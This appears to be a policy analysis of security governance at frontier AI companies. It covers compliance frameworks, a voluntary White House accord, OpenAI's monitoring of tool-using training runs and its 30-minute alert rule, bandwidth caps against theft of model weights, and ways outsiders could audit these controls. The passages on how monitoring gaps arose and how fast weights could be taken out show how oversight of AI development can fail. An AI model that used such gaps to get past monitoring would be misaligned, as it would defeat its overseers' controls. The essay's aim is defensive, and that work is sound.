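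OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its voluntary view of best practice. This separation lets a company set goals beyond what the law requires without making every goal a legal duty. But readers have to check which document contains a promise before assuming a regulator can enforce it.

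Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

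The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might use, so at first they may only be able to check each company against its own rules. That would favour companies that have promised little. The standards could fix this if they cover weight security and set a level that every company must reach. The accord has no legal force, but the government can put pressure on a company in other ways, as it did in June by restricting new models.

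### Do controls and institutions need each other?

The usual claim is that technical controls and institutions complement each other, because people have to fund the controls, limit exceptions and act on alarms, and institutions need logs and tests to know whether staff keep the institution's promises. OpenAI's response to a summer 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face supports this. At about the same time, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra had reached the Critical level.

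OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company already had monitoring for its models, but had applied it mainly to the work it considered most dangerous, and not to every training run in which a model could use tools. The gap therefore came at least as much from OpenAI's decisions about what to monitor as from missing technology.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Approving that expense or postponing a product requires someone with authority over the budget.

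Under another OpenAI rule, the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The value of that hour depends on the technical controls. If a server can send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief could take about 42 gigabytes in an hour, more than half of a one-terabyte model compressed 14-fold. Under a cap of 32 kilobytes per second, the thief would get about 115 megabytes, less than 0.2% of the compressed model. The cap gives staff time to respond, and their response keeps the thief from getting the rest of the model by waiting.

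The biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms left no record while they were off, so the people responsible for the policy could not tell from their logs that it had failed.

These examples are persuasive, but nobody has compared similar companies with and without particular institutions. Some controls also need less supervision than others. A hardware cap keeps working even when nobody reads the alarms, whereas two-party approval can become worthless if the second person approves every request. A company that doubts its own discipline should prefer controls that depend less on daily judgement.

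Institutions can also make security worse. Anthropic wants to gather logs of all its critical AI development in one place, partly to notice insiders who behave suspiciously. The logs would help investigators, but they could also give a thief a detailed record of the company's research. Gathering them in one place also conflicts with RAND's advice to compartmentalise research knowledge. Anthropic would need to guard the combined logs almost as carefully as its weights.

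In July 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its complete risk reports, which it had shared with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice errors in what the reports say about their own team's work. Staff can still report violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

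### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. Outside assessors have certified the general security practices of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its policy about once a year. This review covers procedures rather than results, so it can confirm that a risk report appeared on time but not that the company's security would have stopped a thief.

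Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's revised policy partly fills this gap. When the company holds an external review, the reviewers receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions. They may criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential details. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

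Such a review is compulsory if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research and the redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging the risk themselves. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions do this. The reviewers mainly assess a document, so even a careful one may not notice if Anthropic wrongly believes that a control is active everywhere.

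An auditor with access to logs could test OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, by choosing 60 serious alerts at random and comparing the time of each alert with the time when staff dismissed it or paused the work. If staff had handled 5% of all alerts too slowly, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. The auditor could publish the result without revealing what set off the alerts.

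Logs contain only what the system detected, so auditors also need to test the system by attacking it. An outside team could try to move a harmless file the same size as the weights out of a protected server and record when the alarm sounded. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work with its staff to test its defences using OpenAI's own models. This may well uncover serious weaknesses, but a partner that helps a company improve its security has a different role from an auditor who reports to the public or a regulator.

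Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues consider better audits a priority. They ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and standards for the most demanding attack tests second in value for money. Three of the survey's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and so have a commercial interest in the result. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had affected the recommendations.

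Some details have to stay secret, since a public list of unprotected servers would mainly help thieves. A regulator or an approved auditor can read that list while the public sees only the conclusion, the scope of the test and the number of serious problems still unfixed. A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret report as soon as the report is finished. If the company released the report later, after fixing the weaknesses, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the report hadn't been rewritten, though not that it was true.
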